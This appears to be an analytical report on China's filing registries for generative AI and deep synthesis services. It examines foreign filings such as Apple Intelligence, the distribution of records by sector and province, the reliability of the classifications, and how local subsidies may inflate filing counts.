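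The foreign companies that file mostly use AI to support products they already sell. IKEA filed a shopping assistant that compares products and summarises reviews. GE Healthcare filed a tool that answers questions about the manuals for its medical equipment. Only Canva filed a tool for other businesses, an image generator. Schaefer concludes that foreign companies aren't really competing in generative AI in China, and that regulatory barriers and political risk keep them out.

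All 19 filing numbers are in the deep synthesis list's format, so no foreign company in Trivium's data had an entry on the generative AI list, which requires the harder procedure. A year earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that none of the 117 generative AI products approved by March 2024 was foreign-developed, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Why Apple’s having a rotten time in China*. By November 2025, Qian's data included a few foreign companies, among them Tesla.

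The most prominent foreign filing is for Apple Intelligence, one of seven generative AI services that run on phones that the CAC announced on 15 July 2026. 新浪科技's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) reproduces the regulator's notice, which names Apple Intelligence. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) confirms the filing and lists the other six services as those of Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. It adds that these were the first models made specifically for smartphones that the CAC had cleared.

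Apple relied on Chinese partners. In November 2024, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would have a simple approval process if they used Chinese models the regulator had already approved, and a long and difficult one otherwise (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, 2024). After the July notice, Alibaba said Apple would integrate Qwen, and an unnamed source said Apple's service would also draw on Baidu's models (The Standard, *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with Chinas cyberspace regulator*).

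The notice came about 20 months after the official's remarks. It isn't clear how much of that time was spent on the regulator's review and how much on Apple's engineering and negotiations.

An app that only calls another company's filed model normally needs just a local registration, but Apple completed a full filing, possibly because it had its own model to file. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Apple had trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026).

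Apple's Shanghai subsidiary filed Apple Intelligence, so anyone counting foreign companies has to identify the parent companies of Chinese legal entities. They also have to decide whether "foreign" describes the company or the technology. Apple Intelligence is a foreign company's filing, but it is a poor example of a foreign-developed model entering China independently.

On 9 November 2026, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that the filing now also covered Apple's tablets and laptops. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Apple plans to release the service on iPhones in December but has given no date for the other devices. The extension came too late for the CAC's October total and may not add to the next one, because the CAC could treat it as a change to an existing filing.

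## Which sectors and provinces dominate, and why?

More than half of the generative AI records are for tools that serve no particular industry. Among the rest, education and health are the most common sectors. Beijing, Shanghai and three eastern provinces account for about 80% of the records, and they also dominate China's internet industry. Some local governments reportedly pay companies for completing a filing, which may inflate the counts by an unknown amount.

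### Records by sector

Trivium China sorted its 3,739 records from April 2025 into 25 categories.

| Category | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual and creative tools | 1,114 | 29.8% |
| General-purpose AI | 939 | 25.1% |
| Education | 222 | 5.9% |
| Health | 203 | 5.4% |
| E-commerce | 151 | 4.0% |
| Office productivity | 139 | 3.7% |
| Finance | 132 | 3.5% |
| Information and communications technology | 123 | 3.3% |
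| Government and legal | 115 | 3.1% |
| Entertainment | 97 | 2.6% |
| Industry | 88 | 2.4% |
| Hardware and connected devices | 79 | 2.1% |
| Agriculture | 11 | 0.3% |
| Twelve others | 326 | 8.7% |

The top two categories contain 2,053 records, or 55%. Schaefer calls both "foundational" or "cross-sector" and concludes that Chinese companies were still competing mainly over core technology. But the audio-visual category includes face-swapping, voice-changing and noise-reduction apps, many of which are finished consumer products rather than technology for other products to build on.

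Only 1,104 records, or 30%, are for tools that other businesses can build on, and many of those are simple. The share of foundation models (large models that other products build on) must therefore be much lower than Gradient Flow reported. It took the label literally and wrote that they make up over half of the tools.

The 55% also depends on which categories count as cross-sector. Counting only general-purpose AI gives 25%. Adding office productivity and the small "enterprise" category to Schaefer's two gives 59%.

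### How reliable are the sector labels?

Schaefer used DeepSeek's model to give each record a single label because she considered the sorting too subjective to do reliably herself. She checked 500 of the labels but doesn't report an error rate.

The one-label rule matters most for tools that fit two categories. An algorithm that makes product pictures for online merchants could count as audio-visual or as e-commerce. For many records, DeepSeek also had only a name and perhaps a short description to classify. It probably labeled a vaguely named model as general-purpose AI even if the developer intended it for a particular industry.

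Errors of this kind could overturn the cross-sector majority. If 184 of the 2,053 records (9%) really belonged to a specific sector, with no errors in the other direction, the cross-sector share would fall below half. Such errors would not change the lead of the two big categories over education, because each has more than four times as many records.

The check of 500 records is little help for the small sectors, because a random sample of that size would include about 30 education records but only one or two from agriculture. Education leads health by only 19 records, so the two are best treated as tied.

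The choice of lists also affects the ranking. About 86% of Trivium's records come from the deep synthesis list, whose rule targets altered images, voices and video. The generative AI list looks different, at least in Beijing. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts 164 text models and 37 multimodal models (which handle more than one type of data) among the city's filings.

### Education, health and agriculture

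China's 2021 "Double Reduction" policy devastated the paid tutoring industry, and Trivium China finds that many education companies now appear to be remaking themselves as AI firms. TAL has filed its MathGPT model and an algorithm that assesses Chinese and English learning. Gaotu has three records for foreign language practice, even though the policy essentially banned private English tutoring schools.

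Health has slightly fewer records but attracts more of the big names. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, iFlytek, Inspur, Baichuan, China Mobile and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have all filed health tools, as have two foreign companies, GE and Haleon. Schaefer saw no similar concentration of big names in any other specific sector.

Government tools are mostly chatbots for public services, legal research aids and systems for managing cities. A few help with censorship. One of these, Baize, comes from a joint venture between an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the state newspaper People's Daily. It scans text, video and audio for banned content, fraud and copyright violations.

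Schaefer was surprised to find only 11 agricultural tools in such a large market. She lists possible uses such as yield forecasts, soil analysis and planting schedules. But most of these involve prediction rather than generated content, and a farm company could use them internally. Predictive tools and internal tools would not normally need an entry on these lists, so 11 is weak evidence that Chinese agriculture makes little use of AI.

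The 88 records for industry probably also miss most of what manufacturers do with AI, because tools that work inside a company fall outside the filing rules. 浙江日报's *前8个月，浙江规上人工智能核心产业营收5828.7亿元* (2026) describes two such tools, a vision system that spots microscopic defects in wheel bearings within half a second and a maintenance agent that halved average repair times at a solar company's plant.

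### The 971 "large models"

The 971 records with "large model" (大模型) in their names make up 26% of Trivium's total. Schaefer suspects that most are lightly fine-tuned copies of other models, and names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama as likely originals. Fine-tuning gives an existing model some further training, often on material from one field, and costs far less than training a model from scratch.

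This was a guess, but later figures from Beijing give it some support. Of the city's 201 generative AI filings in January 2026, Beijing Daily classes 109 as fine-tuned from models that had already filed and 92 as independently developed. Beijing has many of China's strongest AI companies, so the fine-tuned share may well be higher elsewhere. The 92 could also include adaptations, because a model based on a foreign one that never filed, such as Llama, would not count as fine-tuned from a filed model.

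In 浙江日报's *浙江加快打造人工智能创新发展高地* (2026), Yuan Jian, the Communist Party secretary of Keqiao district, recommends that counties use open-source models to develop large models for their own industries. Keqiao, a centre of the textile trade, has a textile model in its third version, which may be very useful but doesn't compete with DeepSeek. The paper reports that the model cuts the search for a fabric to minutes and makes pattern design 50% more efficient.

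The name is also unreliable. Chinese officials commonly call the generative AI procedure "large model filing", which gives companies a reason to use the term for almost anything they file. One model may need entries on both lists, so it can account for several of the 971 records.

### Have sector applications taken over?

In 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that China needed a million AI applications but not 100 large models. Schaefer found that the field had become more crowded by April 2025. She expected a few leaders, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, to prevail and most other companies to build on them. Trivium China therefore predicted that filings for foundational models would slow and sector-specific filings would multiply.

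The national totals fit the second half of this prediction better than the first. In 2026, the number of new filings per month rose by about a third, while the number of new registrations per month nearly doubled, from 27.5 to 52.

| | 2025 | January–October 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filings | 446 | 497 | +34% |
| New registrations | 330 | 520 | +89% |

A registration shows that an app reuses a filed model. Schaefer expected this kind of building on others' work. But a registration doesn't identify the app's sector. A hospital's appointment assistant and a general chatbot that call the same model each count as one registration.

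The rise in filings doesn't refute the first half of the prediction either, because not all filings are foundational. More than half of Beijing's were adaptations of models already filed, so foundational filings could have fallen while the total rose.

Beijing's January figures include one of the few sector breakdowns from 2026. Beijing Daily classes 121 of the 201 filings as general-purpose and 80 as industry-specific, in fields such as government, education, tourism and manufacturing. The general-purpose share is 60%, slightly above Trivium's 55% cross-sector share, so there is no sign of a shift towards sector applications. This is a weak test because the figures cover one city and one list and use the city's own labels. They also include every filing since 2023, so a recent change would barely show.

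The evidence so far supports a shift towards reusing models, but it isn't enough to confirm a shift towards particular industries. Testing that properly would mean applying Trivium's categories to the records added since April 2025.

### Records by province

Trivium China found records in 29 of mainland China's 31 provinces, with none in Tibet or Qinghai. The provincial counts add up to 3,726, which leaves 13 records without a province. Some of these are probably models from central state enterprises, whose filing numbers don't include a location.

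More recent totals come from local notices. Beijing's is in 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), Guangdong's in 第一财经's *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) and Shanghai's in 东方财富网's *上海市新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The Guangdong and Shanghai notices date from 11 November, so the table leaves out the three new filings announced for Guangdong and the six for Shanghai. Zhejiang's total is from 浙江日报, which gives no exact number.

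| Province | All records, April 2025 | Share | Generative AI filings, late October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 1,060 | 28% | 325 | 26% |
| Guangdong | 735 | 20% | 227 | 18% |
| Shanghai | 616 | 16% | 207 | 17% |
| Zhejiang | 381 | 10% | over 100 | about 8% |
| Jiangsu | 186 | 5% | – | – |

Looking only at generative AI filings, Qian found the same five provinces on top in November 2025. They accounted for over 80% of the models developed and deployed, and the top three accounted for over 60%. Trivium's shares, which cover both lists, were similar at 79.6% and 64.5%, so the concentration has changed little.

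Beijing's leading share is somewhat smaller than the city has claimed. In January 2026, Beijing Daily put the city's share at 30% of national filings, or 35% with registrations included. The CAC's totals for the end of December were 748 filings and 435 registrations. Beijing's 201 filings were 27% of the national filings, and its 348 filings and registrations were 29% of the combined total. The city may have divided by an older, smaller national total.

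Mismatched dates can also create a false decline in a province's share. Beijing had 279 filings on 19 August, according to 第一财经's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or 25% of the national total at the end of that month. 界面's *北京市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 296 five days later, which raises the share to 27%. Beijing's share has stayed at 26–27% since the end of 2025.

Guangdong's filings grew quickly in the autumn, from 194 on 3 September (界面新闻, *广东省新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026) to 266 on 24 November. The last 36 came in a single notice (第一财经, *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), too late for a fair comparison with the CAC's October total.

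Shanghai looks much stronger when registrations are counted as well as filings. It had 211 registrations according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026), and 187 filings a week earlier according to 第一财经's *上海市新增16款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). By October, Shanghai had 253 registrations and Guangdong had 108, as 证券时报's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) shows. Guangdong ranks second by filings alone, but Shanghai leads it by about 460 to 335 when filings and registrations are combined.

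### Headquarters and talent

The simplest explanation for the concentration is that companies file where they have their offices, and most of China's internet companies are in the same few places. We can roughly check this by comparing Trivium's records with the regional shares of larger internet companies' revenue in *2026年1—5月份互联网和相关服务业运行情况* (2026), a release from the industry ministry's monitoring bureau (运行监测协调局).

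| Region | Share of records, April 2025 | Share of internet revenue, January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 87% | 91% |
| Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui | 33% | 32% |
| Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | 30% | 33% |

Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai and Zhejiang are also among the top five provinces by internet revenue. That is a close match, given that the figures are a year apart and measure different things. The fifth, Guizhou, has only 17 records. It is known for its data centres, and a company can earn money from servers there without offering a chatbot to the public.

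A province's filing count is a poor measure of the quality of its models. Zhejiang has less than a third as many filings as Beijing, even though Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in its capital, Hangzhou, and the province has 2,112 core AI companies, according to 浙江日报. Qwen and DeepSeek are two of the most widely used model families in the world, but each counts the same toward Zhejiang's total as an obscure chatbot.

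### Local rewards for filing

Qian argues that local subsidies also influence the geographic distribution of filings. She reports that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for model filings from 2 million yuan (about $286,000) to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer one-time payments of 0.5 to 5 million yuan per filing.

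These amounts rest on Qian's article, but an official document confirms that Shanghai subsidises AI more broadly. 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. Unlike the payments Qian describes, these vouchers lower a company's costs rather than reward it for filing.

The rewards are large enough to matter to companies. Qian notes that MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's higher reward. For a company that only fine-tunes an existing model, the reward could be much larger than the cost of computing.

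Rewards could distort the counts in two ways. A company that could have called Qwen directly and registered its app might instead fine-tune a model slightly and complete a full filing, which would raise the national total without adding much new technology. Or a group with offices in several cities might file through its subsidiary in the city that offers the largest reward. The national total would stay the same, but the filing would be counted in a different province.

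Local governments also have political reasons to want high numbers. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, cited the city's lead in his annual report to the municipal legislature, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). The city also helps companies file. gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to one-on-one guidance from officials. Faster processing raises the count in the short run even if companies build no additional products.

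Qian warns against treating the counts as a measure of innovation, but she doesn't estimate how many filings the rewards produced. The regional pattern can't show whether the rewards increased filings, because rich places have both more AI companies and more money for subsidies, and would lead either way.

The published data would allow a better test. Deep synthesis filing numbers begin with a district code, such as Xuhui's 310104 in the number for IKEA's shopping assistant. A researcher could match companies on the generative AI list to these codes and see whether filings rose faster in Xuhui than in neighbouring districts after the reward increased. Until then, it is reasonable to think that headquarters locations explain most of the regional pattern and that rewards inflate the totals somewhat.

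### Provinces with few records

The ten provinces with eight records or fewer in April 2025 had 55 in total, fewer than Alibaba alone. Trivium China points out that state-linked organisations sometimes hold most of the records in these provinces, compared with 22% nationally. They hold three of the five records in Inner Mongolia and four of the seven in Jilin. In Guangxi, Qian found that a government information centre had built a model for legal cooperation with Southeast Asia.

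Schaefer's explanation is that in less developed regions only government-linked organisations have the money for such projects, and they will follow a political directive to pursue AI even without clear demand. This is plausible, but the pattern rests on very few records. If each record had a 22% chance of being state-linked, a province with five or seven records would have a state-linked majority about 5–7% of the time by chance. With ten such small provinces, two state-linked majorities are not very surprising. Reclassifying one company would also end the majority in either Inner Mongolia or Jilin.
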